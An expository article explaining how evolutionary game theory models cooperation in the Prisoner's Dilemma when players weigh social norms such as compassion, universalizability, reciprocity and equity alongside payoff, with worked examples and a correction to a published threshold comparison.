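# How evolutionary game theory models cooperation under social norms that go beyond payoff maximisation

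## The Prisoner's Dilemma and how behaviour spreads in a population

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours become common or rare when the success of each depends on what everybody else does. Biologists and economists use it to study, among other things, why animals and people cooperate, that is, accept a loss so that somebody else can benefit. In the standard models, each individual has a fixed way of acting, meetings between individuals yield a payoff such as food or money, and ways of acting that earn more become more common. If two individuals meet only once, this process ends with nobody cooperating.

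In a newer group of models, players care about a social norm, such as compassion or fairness, as well as their payoff, and both affect their choices. *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) presents a model of this kind and uses it to compare four norms. Like most work in the field, it starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent or confess and incriminate the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reduces the story to two moves, cooperate (stay silent) and defect (confess), and four payoffs. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If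 only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Mintz and Fu compare their norms on a game with the following numbers, which are the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 0.7 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 1 | P = 0.6 |

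Defecting earns a player 1 instead of 0.7 against a cooperator, and 0.6 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore earns more whatever the partner does, so a player can choose it without assuming anything about the partner's reasoning or motives. But if both players defect, each earns 0.6 instead of the 0.7 they would have earned by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

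The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma with two parameters instead of four. A cooperator pays a cost c and the partner receives a benefit b, with b larger than c. Two cooperators get b − c each, two defectors get 0, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gets b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Defecting saves c whoever the partner is. But in the game in the table, defecting gains 0.3 against a cooperator and 0.6 against a defector, so a motive strong enough to overcome the first temptation may be too weak for the second.

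Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability of cooperating, so 0 is pure defection, 1 is pure cooperation, and 0.5 is a coin toss. If a player cooperates with probability x and the partner with probability y, the player's expected payoff is

p(x,y) = xy·R + x(1−y)·S + (1−x)y·T + (1−x)(1−y)·P.

Each term is one of the four payoffs multiplied by the chance of that outcome. In the game in the table, against a partner who cooperates 80% of the time, a player who always cooperates expects 0.56, one who tosses a coin expects 0.74, and one who always defects expects 0.92. The expected payoff p(x,y) is a straight line in x, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma it always slopes downwards, so a player who cares only about payoff will choose x = 0 against every y. In the donation game the formula simplifies to p(x,y) = by − cx, where the benefit by depends on the partner's strategy and the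 cost cx on the player's own.

When players can use mixed strategies, full cooperation gives two players their highest joint payoff only if R is at least the average of T and S, a condition that some authors include in the definition of the game. Mintz and Fu mention a Prisoner's Dilemma that violates it, with T = 1, R = 0.2, P = 0.1 and S = 0. Two players who each cooperate with probability 4/7 expect about 0.33 each, against 0.2 for a pair who always cooperate, because one of them gets the large temptation payoff often enough to make up for the lower payoffs. In such a game, a norm of doing what would be best if everyone did it does not recommend full cooperation.

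### Letting payoff do the choosing

So far we have assumed that players reason about each other's choices. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe the problem with this assumption, which is that A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. In the 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price avoided this problem by dropping the reasoning. They treated payoff as reproductive fitness, so that individuals carry a strategy and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. The same mathematics works for culture if people copy the behaviour of those who are doing better than they are.

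The best-known equation for this process is the replicator equation. It describes a very large, well-mixed population, one in which every pair is equally likely to meet. Each strategy grows at a rate equal to its own average payoff minus the average payoff of the whole population. If q is the share of cooperators, and π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, the equation becomes

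dq/dt = q(1−q)(π_C − π_D).

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability q and a defector otherwise, so π_C = Rq + S(1−q). In the same way π_D = Tq + P(1−q). Subtracting one from the other gives

π_C − π_D = −[(T−R)q + (P−S)(1−q)].

T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so the bracket is positive for every q and the share of cooperators falls until none remain. In the game in the table, when 90% of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.63 on average and defectors earn 0.96. A population of only cooperators would stay as it is, but one defector is enough to start the decline. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, put games like this in a "pure dominance" class, where a single strategy attracts the population from every mixed starting point. That strategy, here defection, is also evolutionarily stable, which means that a rare mutant cannot invade it.

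For the donation game, the equation can be solved exactly. Cooperators always earn c less than defectors, so dq/dt = −cq(1−q), and a population that starts with 99% cooperators is down to 1% after about 9.2/c units of time. The benefit b does not appear in the equation, however large it is, because cooperators and defectors receive cooperative acts equally often in a well-mixed population. The average payoff, (b−c)q, falls towards zero along with the share of cooperators.

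### Chance, mutation and fixation

The replicator equation leaves out chance. In a real population of a few hundred, a good strategy can die out because its only carrier was unlucky, and a poor one can spread by chance. Mintz and Fu therefore also simulate a finite population with a Fisher process, which replaces the whole generation at once. Each individual meets all the others and has fitness exp(β × average payoff). The next generation is the same size, and each member's parent is drawn at random with probability proportional to fitness.

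The parameter β is the selection strength. When β = 0, everyone has the same fitness and only chance matters. The exponential keeps fitness positive even when payoffs are negative, and it makes relative fitness depend only on payoff differences. A defector who earns 0.33 more than a cooperator, as in the example above, has 1.4 times the cooperator's fitness at β = 1 and 27 times at β = 10. Models of imitation use β in much the same way, with one individual copying another with a probability that rises with the payoff gap. At a gap of 0.33, the chance of copying the more successful player is 58% for β = 1 and 96% for β = 10.

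Reproduction and copying can only spread strategies that someone already has. New strategies arise through mutation, a small chance that an individual takes up a random strategy instead of inheriting or copying one. If mutations are very rare, the population is nearly always uniform, because a mutant's strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next mutant arrives. A complete takeover is called fixation. In a population of N, a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1/N probability of fixation, so selection favours a mutant whose probability is higher than 1/N and opposes one whose probability is lower.

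For the donation game under the imitation process, Traulsen and Hauert's formulas give the fixation probability exactly. These are the values for b = 3, c = 1 and a population of 100:

| Selection strength β | One cooperator takes over defectors | One defector takes over cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.57% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 9.8% |

If mutations between cooperation and defection are very rare and equally common in both directions, a population at β = 0.01 spends about 73% of its time in defection. At β = 0.1, it spends almost all of its time there. When selection is weak, chance therefore makes defection less dominant than the replicator equation predicts, but defection is still more common than cooperation.

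Population size also affects how defection spreads. Traulsen and Hauert simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, starting from 20% defectors and averaging over 100,000 runs. With 10,000 players, the runs stayed close together as defection rose, but with 100 players they soon scattered widely. The replicator equation describes populations large enough for chance to average out.

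Cooperation is nevertheless common in nature, and people in experiments do not always defect. Biologists usually explain this by adding some structure that changes who meets whom or what happens afterwards. Relatives may interact with relatives, neighbours with neighbours, or groups may compete. The same two individuals may also meet repeatedly, so that defecting in one round can reduce a player's payoff in later ones. Repetition can promote cooperation very strongly. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1%, playing repeated games with strategies that respond to the previous round. The populations reached the maximum possible payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma in the study, although many earlier simulations, typically with smaller populations and rarer mutations, had found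 cooperation only when cooperators gave up little relative to the benefit they provided. Mintz and Fu left out repetition and spatial structure and kept the population well mixed, to see what norms can do without them.

### What counts as a norm

Writers on the evolution of norms use "norm" for quite different things, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Economists often use "norm" to mean a pattern of behaviour that sustains itself. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, defines norms as behaviour that people want to follow as long as they expect others to follow it, and gives retiring at 65 as an example. In game theory, such a norm is an equilibrium, usually one of several, which is why neighbouring societies can end up with different norms. Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cannot be a norm in this sense if players care only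 about their payoffs, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate still does better by defecting. It can become one only if something else, such as social disapproval, is added to the payoffs.

Identifying norms with regular behaviour is also a problem, because a norm can influence people even when they don't follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik people, described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their catch. The duty to share explains why they hunted alone, even though nobody was sharing.

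In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation even if they will never meet them again. A norm in this setting is a rule that specifies who deserves help and how an action changes the reputations of those involved. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, for instance, one kind of norm requires a donor with a bad reputation to help a recipient with a good one. Such a norm is stable only if helping gives the donor a better chance of regaining a good reputation than refusing does, and if the benefit of help is large enough relative to its cost. The players in these models may be entirely selfish and help because a bad reputation lowers their payoffs.

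The models examined here use the word "norm" in yet another sense, to mean a motive inside the player. The player values following the norm even when it brings no payoff and nobody is watching. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held a similar view in the 1930s and 1950s, arguing that people take in their society's norms as children until those norms become part of what they want. Mathematically, the player's utility, which is the quantity a player maximises when choosing, includes one term for the norm and another for payoff. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024) call these norm-utility models in *Modelling social norms*.

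Gavrilets and colleagues also distinguish the beliefs that can contribute to such a motive. A descriptive norm is a belief about what other people do, an injunctive norm is a belief about what others think people should do, and a personal norm is a belief about what one ought to do oneself. The motive in Mintz and Fu's model is closest to a personal norm, since how much a player cares about compassion does not depend on what others think. This simplifies human behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that beliefs about what others approve of often guide behaviour when private convictions do not.

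### The puzzle

Once the norm is a motive, players choose by utility, but their payoff determines how many offspring or imitators they have. Mintz and Fu conclude that selection should remove all concern for the norm, because a player who maximises payoff alone does at least as well against any given partner as a player who maximises anything else. In a population of defectors playing the game in the table, someone who cooperates out of compassion earns 0 while the others earn about 0.6, so at β = 1 each defector has about 1.8 times the compassionate player's fitness.

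Following a norm lowers a player's payoff against any given partner, and payoff decides who multiplies. Norm-following may still last if partners can see how a player is inclined to act and adjust their own choices to it, because a compassionate player and a selfish one may then face different conduct. The argument that norm-following cannot last assumes that both face the same conduct.

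## How a norm is written into a player's decision

In the model of Mintz and Fu, a partner's conduct depends on the kind of player it faces. Every player has two traits, which offspring inherit apart from occasional mutations. The norm weight v, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the norm counts relative to payoff. The default strategy is the probability of cooperating that a player enters a meeting with. When two players meet, each sees the other's default strategy but not their norm weight.

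### The decision rule

A player with norm weight v who meets a partner with default strategy y chooses the x that makes this utility as large as possible:

u(x,y) = (1−v)·p(x,y) + v·f(x,y).

Here p(x,y) is the player's expected payoff, and the norm function f(x,y) scores how well the choice satisfies the norm. With v = 0 the player maximises payoff, and with v = 1 the player follows the norm at any cost. At v = 0.25, payoff counts three times as much as the norm. (The preprint prints "argmin" in this formula, which would have players minimise their utility. The slides of a later talk, *The Evolution of Pro-Social Norms* (Mintz and Fu, 2024), have the correct "argmax".)

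Both players choose at the same time, and each responds to the other's default strategy rather than the other's actual choice. Suppose Ann and Ben play the game from the previous section, with T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.6 and S = 0. The norm is compassion, so f is the partner's payoff, and both players give it a weight of v = 0.4. Ann's default is to defect and Ben's is to cooperate. Given Ben's default, Ann's utility is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7 if she cooperates and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 if she defects, so she cooperates. Given Ann's default, Ben's utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if he cooperates and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6 if he defects, so he defects. Ann gets the sucker's payoff of 0, and Ben gets 1.

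Ann's utility from this outcome is 0.4, because she cares about Ben's payoff of 1, but she reproduces as someone who earned 0.

Mintz and Fu consider several possibilities for what happens to a player's default after a meeting. The player's latest choice may become the new default, in which case Ann would enter her next meeting as a cooperator. The default may also move part of the way towards the latest choice, or stay the same for life. Mintz and Fu argue that in all these cases partners can learn the default by watching the player's past actions. This is convincing when the default follows behaviour, but less so when it is fixed. A player with v = 0 and a fixed default of 1 defects in every meeting, so observers would expect defection, yet under the rule partners still respond to the default of 1.

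In Mintz and Fu's model, players cannot see each other's norm weights. If they could, norm-followers could single each other out for help. Biologists call this green-beard altruism, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. It is already known to support cooperation, so Mintz and Fu wanted to test norms without it.

### Four norm functions

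The rule works with any function of the two strategies. Mintz and Fu compare four such functions, and the table shows the functions' values in the same game against a partner who cooperates 80% of the time by default. The last row gives the player's own payoff.

| Norm | f(x,y) | Always cooperate (x = 1) | Match the partner (x = 0.8) | Always defect (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | p(y,x) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
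| Universalizability | p(x,x) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Reciprocity | exp(−(x−y)²) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Equity | exp(−(p(x,y)−p(y,x))²) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Own payoff | p(x,y) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The compassion function is the partner's payoff. Cooperating instead of defecting raises it by 0.64, and a player with v = 0.5 gives that gain the same weight as the loss of 0.36 in their own payoff. Economists have long used weighted sums of this kind to describe altruism. López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, traces them to Francis Edgeworth in 1881.

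Universalizability comes from Immanuel Kant's idea of judging an action by what would happen if everyone did it. Its function is the payoff a player would get if both sides used x, so the partner's actual strategy has no effect on it. Cooperating scores only 0.1 more than defecting because that is the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection in this game. A player who tosses a coin to decide scores 0.575, less than cooperating or defecting outright. The norm also covers some acts that compassion misses, such as Mintz and Fu's example of littering, which harms nobody in particular but becomes a problem when everyone does it.

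Under reciprocity, a player scores 1 when their strategy matches the partner's, and the score falls as the two strategies differ more in either direction. The partner in the table cooperates 80% of the time, so a player who always cooperates is too generous by 0.2 and scores 0.96. A player who cooperates 60% of the time is too mean by 0.2 and gets the same score.

The equity function compares the two players' expected payoffs and is highest when they are equal. The difference between them is (S−T)(x−y), so equity is the reciprocity function with the gap between strategies multiplied by T−S. In this game T−S = 1, so the two norms are identical. With T = 5 and S = 1, the gap is multiplied by four, and the player who always cooperates scores 0.53 for equity instead of 0.96. Because the function uses expected payoffs, two players who each toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate satisfy the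 norm perfectly, although half the time one of them exploits the other.

### Penalties for deviating

Other researchers start from an action that the player thinks they ought to take and subtract a penalty for departing from it. Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, uses a utility with four such penalties, and Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, adopt the same form. Their symbol y means something different from the partner's default, so the letters here are changed:

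u = p(x,e) − A₁(x−m)² − A₂(x−a)² − A₃(x−e)² − A₄(x−G)².

- e is the action the player believes their peers will take. It affects the expected payoff p(x,e), and the A₃ term is the discomfort of behaving differently from everyone else.
- m is the player's personal norm, the action they think right in itself. Departing from it causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own convictions.
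- a is the action the player believes their peers think they should take. Departing from it brings disapproval.
- G is the action that an authority prescribes, such as a school, a church or a government.

The weights A₁ to A₄ are zero or positive and differ between people. Each gap is squared, so doubling it quadruples the penalty. Gavrilets halves every penalty, which only changes the scale of the weights.

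To see what the weights do, take the donation game with c = 1 and a player whose personal norm is full cooperation, m = 1, and who has no other norm motives. Raising x a little costs 1 per unit in payoff and reduces the penalty by 2A₁(1−x) per unit. The player therefore raises x until the two are equal, which happens at x = 1 − 1/(2A₁):

| Weight on the personal norm, A₁ | Probability of cooperating |
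|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.90 |

If the player with A₁ = 2 also wants to conform, with A₃ = 1, they cooperate 50% of the time instead of 75% when they expect their peers to defect, and 83% of the time when they expect their peers to cooperate. In general, the best x in this game is the average of the four targets m, a, e and G, weighted by A₁ to A₄, minus c/(2(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)). If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best x is 0 or 1 respectively.

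The targets can also change. Alger and colleagues give the example of someone who sees no reason to wash their hands until they learn about the benefits of hygiene. In Gavrilets's model, people also shift their personal norms towards their own past behaviour. Suppose that the player with A₁ = 2 and no desire to conform moves their norm a tenth of the way towards their behaviour after every round. They always cooperate 0.25 less than they think they should, so the norm falls by 0.025 per round, and after 30 rounds they have stopped cooperating. Gavrilets and colleagues describe a similar result for whole groups. Unless an authority promotes some other action or some individuals refuse to change, average behaviour ends up close to what maximises individual payoff, and people's beliefs come to justify it.

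### Reputation and the cost of breaking a norm

Economists began to put norms into utility functions with Akerlof (1980), *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence*. Akerlof showed that a custom that costs people money can survive if breaking it also damages their reputation. Without that damage, one would expect a few people with unusual tastes to break the custom first. Their example would weaken everyone else's belief in it, and more people would break it until it disappeared.

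In the simplified version by Gavrilets and colleagues, a person either follows the custom (x = 1) or breaks it (x = 0), and has the utility

u(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1−x)b − A₂(1−x)B,

where π(x) is the material payoff, b is 1 for people who believe in the custom and 0 for those who don't, and B is the share of believers in the population. The penalties apply only to someone who breaks it. A person who doesn't believe in the custom may still follow it, because the reputation term depends on other people's beliefs.

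Booth (1985), in *The free rider problem and a social custom model of trade union membership*, used the same idea to explain why workers join unions that would raise their wages whether or not they joined. Its workers are identical, so the only stable outcomes are that everyone joins or nobody does. Naylor (1989), in *A Social Custom Model of Collective Action*, let people differ in how much they care about their reputation. A person joins if this sensitivity times the share of people who have joined is at least as large as the cost of joining. Suppose the cost is 16 and sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If half the population has joined, the 68% of people with a sensitivity of 32 or more want to be members, so membership grows until it settles at 80%. If only 10% have joined, even the most sensitive person would gain only 10 from joining, which is less than the cost, so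 membership collapses. The tipping point between growth and collapse is 20%. If the cost rises above 25, no positive level of membership can last.

Naylor also considers believers who feel guilty about staying out, no matter how many others have joined. In the example, guilt worth 8 halves the sensitivity a believer needs to join, and guilt worth 16 or more makes a believer join even if nobody else does.

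In the model of López-Pérez, a norm is a list of the permitted actions at every point where a player has to decide. Selfish players ignore it. Principled players who break it lose γ times the number of players who kept it, so the loss is smaller when others have broken it too. López-Pérez interprets this loss as shame. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money, say 10 dollars, and decides how much of it to give to a passive partner. If the norm is equal sharing, a principled player with γ = 4 keeps everything, and one with γ = 6 gives away 5. The gift jumps from 0 to 5 when γ passes half the sum, because any gift other than 5 breaks the norm and brings the same loss. As López-Pérez acknowledges, real offers are usually scattered between nothing and half.

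In Ann and Ben's Prisoner's Dilemma, the same model leads to conditional cooperation. López-Pérez's norm, which combines a large total payoff with equality, requires both players to cooperate. A principled player who defects against a cooperator gains 0.3 but loses γ for breaking the norm, so a player with γ above 0.3 cooperates if they expect their partner to cooperate. If they expect their partner to defect, they lose nothing by breaking the norm, so they defect however large γ is.

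### What each form can express

The principled player in that example acts on a belief about the partner, which may be wrong. Players in Mintz and Fu's model need no such belief because they see the partner's default. The model's norm function depends only on the two strategies, so it cannot distinguish what a partner does from what other people approve of, and it includes neither disapproval by third parties nor an authority. The five-term utility has separate terms for all of these. It can therefore describe a group in which most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they wrongly believe the others support it. In *Social norms and cooperation*, McCannon (2018) also makes the value of compliance depend on beliefs, and finds that both players can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they care enough about complying.

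The five-term utility does not include the partner's payoff. A player can have a personal norm of cooperating, but the penalty for breaking it is the same however much defection harms the partner. In Mintz and Fu's model, by contrast, compassion depends on the size of that harm.

A list of permitted actions need not mention payoffs, so López-Pérez's approach also covers dress codes, etiquette and honesty. However, the modeller has to supply the list. To keep the model simple, López-Pérez also leaves out other people's intentions, while accepting that they are important in real decisions.

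### One norm, several functions

Even after choosing a norm, a modeller still has to choose its formula. Mintz and Fu point out that they could have written fairness as minus the absolute difference between the payoffs, or as minus an even power of that difference. In the game above, the choice matters a great deal. These are the decisions of a player with v = 0.25 who meets a full cooperator, where z is the difference between the two expected payoffs:

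| Fairness function | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| −\|z\| | 100% |
| −z² | 55% |
| exp(−z²) | 0% |

Under the exponential function, the score hardly falls once the payoffs are far apart, so a player at this norm weight never gains enough fairness from cooperating to make up for the lost payoff. Against a full defector, all three functions lead to defection at every norm weight, because defecting both maximises the player's payoff and makes the payoffs equal.

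The effect of a norm can also depend on the units of payoff. At a norm weight of v = 0.5, a player with the reciprocity norm cooperates with a full cooperator 85% of the time. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, the same player always defects, because the reciprocity score still cannot exceed 1. A compassionate player makes the same choice in both cases, because the partner's payoff also grows tenfold. The same norm weight therefore doesn't measure the same strength of conviction under different norms.

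The two approaches can turn the same moral idea into different behaviour. Alger and colleagues suggest that evolution should have made the personal norm the action that would earn the most if everyone took it. In this game that action is full cooperation, as it is for universalizability. Under the squared penalty, a player with this personal norm who meets a full cooperator cooperates 50% of the time at A₁ = 0.3 and 90% of the time at A₁ = 1.5. Every increase in A₁ above 0.15 makes the player cooperate more and earn less from that partner. With the universalizability function, the player always defects when v is below 0.75 and always cooperates when it is above, so a small increase in v usually changes neither the player's behaviour nor their payoff.

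## How norm-followers act in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The jump at v = 0.75 comes from a comparison that also determines how compassionate players behave. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own payoff by some amount g and raises the norm score by some amount h. Payoff has weight 1−v in the utility and the norm has weight v, so a player choosing between full cooperation and full defection cooperates if vh is larger than (1−v)g. Solving for v turns this into

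v > g/(g+h).

The loss g is the same under every norm. It is T−R against a full cooperator and P−S against a full defector. Against a partner who cooperates by default with probability y, it is the weighted average of the two, y(T−R) + (1−y)(P−S). In the game with T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.6 and S = 0, the two losses are 0.3 and 0.6. Compassion and universalizability differ in the gain h.

### Compassion

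For a compassionate player, h is the amount that the partner gains. Cooperating gives a cooperating partner R instead of S, a gain of R−S, and gives a defecting partner T instead of P, a gain of T−P. In both cases g and h add up to T−S, so the two thresholds have the same denominator:

c₁ = (T−R)/(T−S) and c₀ = (P−S)/(T−S).

A player cooperates with a full cooperator if their norm weight is above c₁, and with a full defector if it is above c₀. In the example, c₁ = 0.3 and c₀ = 0.6, which gives three kinds of player:

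| Norm weight | Partner cooperates by default | Partner defects by default | Kind of player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Defect | Defect | Defector |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Cooperate | Defect | Conditional cooperator |
| Above 0.6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperator |

Ann and Ben both had a norm weight of 0.4 and were conditional cooperators, so each took the other's default action.

If the partner cooperates by default with probability y, the threshold moves in a straight line from c₀ to c₁ as y rises from 0 to 1, and in this game it is 0.6 − 0.3y. A conditional cooperator with a weight of 0.4 therefore cooperates with anyone whose default is above two thirds, and one with a weight of 0.5 cooperates with anyone whose default is above one third. Neither copies the partner's probability, because both payoffs in the utility are linear in x, so their weighted sum is also linear and is highest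 at one end. A compassionate player therefore cooperates fully or not at all, unless their weight is exactly at the threshold, in which case every x is equally good.

Since a weight of 0.5 counts both players' payoffs equally, only someone who cares more about the partner than about themselves will cooperate with a defector in this game. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) uses a different formula for altruists, own payoff plus α times the partner's payoff, with α between 0 and 1. Since α = v/(1−v), the thresholds on this scale are 0.43 and 1.5. The threshold for cooperating with a defector is 1.5, so none of the altruists in that model would do so in this game.

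When two conditional cooperators meet, the outcome depends on their defaults. If they have the same default, both follow it. If their defaults differ, they end up like Ann and Ben, and the one who arrived as a defector is exploited. Mintz and Fu therefore count conditional cooperators as two types, according to their current default, which reduces the whole range of weights and defaults to four types of player. This works only if defaults follow behaviour, because with fixed defaults conditional cooperators could still treat someone who always cooperates as a defector.

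### Games without conditional cooperators

Conditional cooperators exist only if c₁ is below c₀. The range of norm weights between them, the conditional band, has the width

c₀ − c₁ = (R+P−S−T)/(T−S).

This is positive only if R+P > S+T, or equivalently P−S > T−R, which means that a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. A player with an intermediate weight can then cooperate with a cooperator but defect against a defector.

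In the donation game, both temptations equal c and the partner's gain is always b, so both thresholds are c/(b+c), or 0.25 when b = 3 and c = 1. A compassionate player defects against everyone below that weight and cooperates with everyone above it, so a study of compassion that used only the donation game would never find a conditional cooperator.

If S+T is larger than R+P, the order of the thresholds reverses, and players whose norm weights fall between them cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. In the game with T = 1, R = 0.2, P = 0.1 and S = 0, for example, c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.8, so most of the possible norm weights produce this behaviour.

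A player with v = 0.5 always tries to do the opposite of the partner, because such a player in effect maximises the sum of the two payoffs. That sum is 1 when one player cooperates and the other defects, compared with 0.4 for two cooperators and 0.2 for two defectors. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's own payoff by 0.1 but raises the partner's by 0.9, and defecting against a cooperator raises the player's own payoff by 0.8 but lowers the partner's by only 0.2. Two such players can easily fail to coordinate. If both have defection as their default, both cooperate and earn 0.2 each. If their latest choices then become their new defaults, both defect at the next meeting and earn 0.1 each, and they go on alternating.

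Alger and Weibull found that the same reversal can prevent cooperation in repeated games. They studied pairs of equally altruistic players who cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. This threat is credible only if players would rather defect than cooperate against a defector. With T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, players whose level of altruism α is below 1/4 would, so they can sustain cooperation if they care enough about future payoffs. Players with α above 2/3 cooperate without a threat. Between these values, players are too altruistic to punish a defector but not altruistic enough to resist exploiting a cooperator, so the strategy fails however patient they are. With R = 8 and P = 4 instead, R+P exceeds S+T. Players now prefer to cooperate with a cooperator when α is above 1/4 and to punish a defector when α is below 2/3, so sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation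 at every level of altruism.

### Universalizability

Under universalizability, h is the difference between the payoff when both players cooperate and the payoff when both defect. This is R−P, whatever the partner does. Adding it to the two losses gives

u₁ = (T−R)/(T−P) and u₀ = (P−S)/(R−S).

With R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, u₁ = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and u₀ = 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857. Players below 0.75 defect against everyone, players above 0.857 cooperate with everyone, and those in between are conditional cooperators. Alger and Weibull derived the same threshold for cooperating with a cooperator for players with this kind of utility, whom they call *Homo moralis*.

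These formulas compare only full cooperation with full defection, so they are valid only if nothing in between is better. The payoff when both players cooperate with probability x is

p(x,x) = P + (S+T−2P)x + (R+P−S−T)x².

If R+P > S+T, the x² term is positive and the curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one end. Adding the player's own payoff, which is linear in x, doesn't change this. This is why tossing a coin scored less than either extreme in the example. Half of the meetings between two coin-tossers pair a cooperator with a defector, and these outcomes average only 0.5.

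Universalizability produces a conditional band under the same condition as compassion does. In the donation game, both thresholds equal c/b, which is one third for b = 3 and c = 1, so it produces no conditional cooperators there either.

The 2024 preprint that introduced the model wrongly states that u₁ is below c₁ and u₀ is above c₀, so that the conditional band is wider under universalizability than under compassion. Mintz (2025) repeats this statement in the doctoral thesis *Evolutionary Dynamics of Artificial Agents*, in a chapter adapted from the 2024 article in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*.

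The statement about u₀ is correct, but the one about u₁ is not. u₁ and c₁ both have the numerator T−R, but u₁ has the smaller denominator, T−P instead of T−S, so u₁ is always larger than c₁. Universalizability therefore raises both thresholds, because it rewards cooperation less. A universalizing player gains R−P in norm score by cooperating, while a compassionate player gains R−S or T−P, both of which are larger in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

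The conditional band is also narrower under universalizability, by the factor

(R−P)(T−S) / ((R−S)(T−P)).

This is always below 1, because the denominator exceeds the numerator by (T−R)(P−S), which is positive. Some of the games that Mintz and Fu use in their work show how much the factor varies. All of them have T = 1 and S = 0:

| R | P | Compassion: c₁ and c₀ | Band width | Universalizability: u₁ and u₀ | Band width |
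|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 and 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 and 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.13 and 0.22 | 0.097 |

The norms are nearly equivalent when R is close to T and P is close to S, since mutual cooperation is then almost as good as exploiting the other player, and mutual defection is almost as bad as being exploited. They differ most when R and P are close together. If players' norm weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6 has 30% conditional cooperators and 30% defectors under compassion, compared with 11% conditional cooperators and 75% defectors under universalizability.

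Measuring compassion by α instead of v gives a similar result, which is worth checking because a norm weight need not mean the same thing under two norms. In the same game, the band runs from 0.43 to 1.5 for compassion and from 0.75 to 0.86 for universalizability. In general, a conditional band exists only if R−S is larger than T−P, and Alger and Weibull show that mutual cooperation then requires less altruism than morality to be an equilibrium. On the α scale, the threshold for cooperating with a defector is also higher for compassion than for universalizability, so the compassion band extends further in both directions.

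In simulations, cooperation could invade defecting populations in more games under universalizability than under compassion. Mintz attributes this to a wider band, but the band is not wider, so the result must have another explanation.

### When full cooperation is not best for everyone

The function p(x,x) is also the average payoff in a population where everyone cooperates with probability x. If S+T is larger than R+P, its x² term is negative, so the curve bends downwards and may have its peak somewhere between 0 and 1. The peak is at

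x = 1/2 + (R−P) / (2(S+T−R−P)),

unless this is above 1, in which case full cooperation is best. It is below 1 only if S+T is larger than 2R.

In the game with T = 1, R = 0.2, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the formula gives the cooperation level of 4/7 (about 0.57) mentioned earlier. The average payoff at this level is about 0.33, compared with 0.2 under full cooperation. About 49% of meetings pair a cooperator with a defector, whose payoffs average 0.5. Two players who could agree to take turns defecting would do better, averaging 0.5 each, but players who randomise independently end up with one cooperator and one defector at most half the time.

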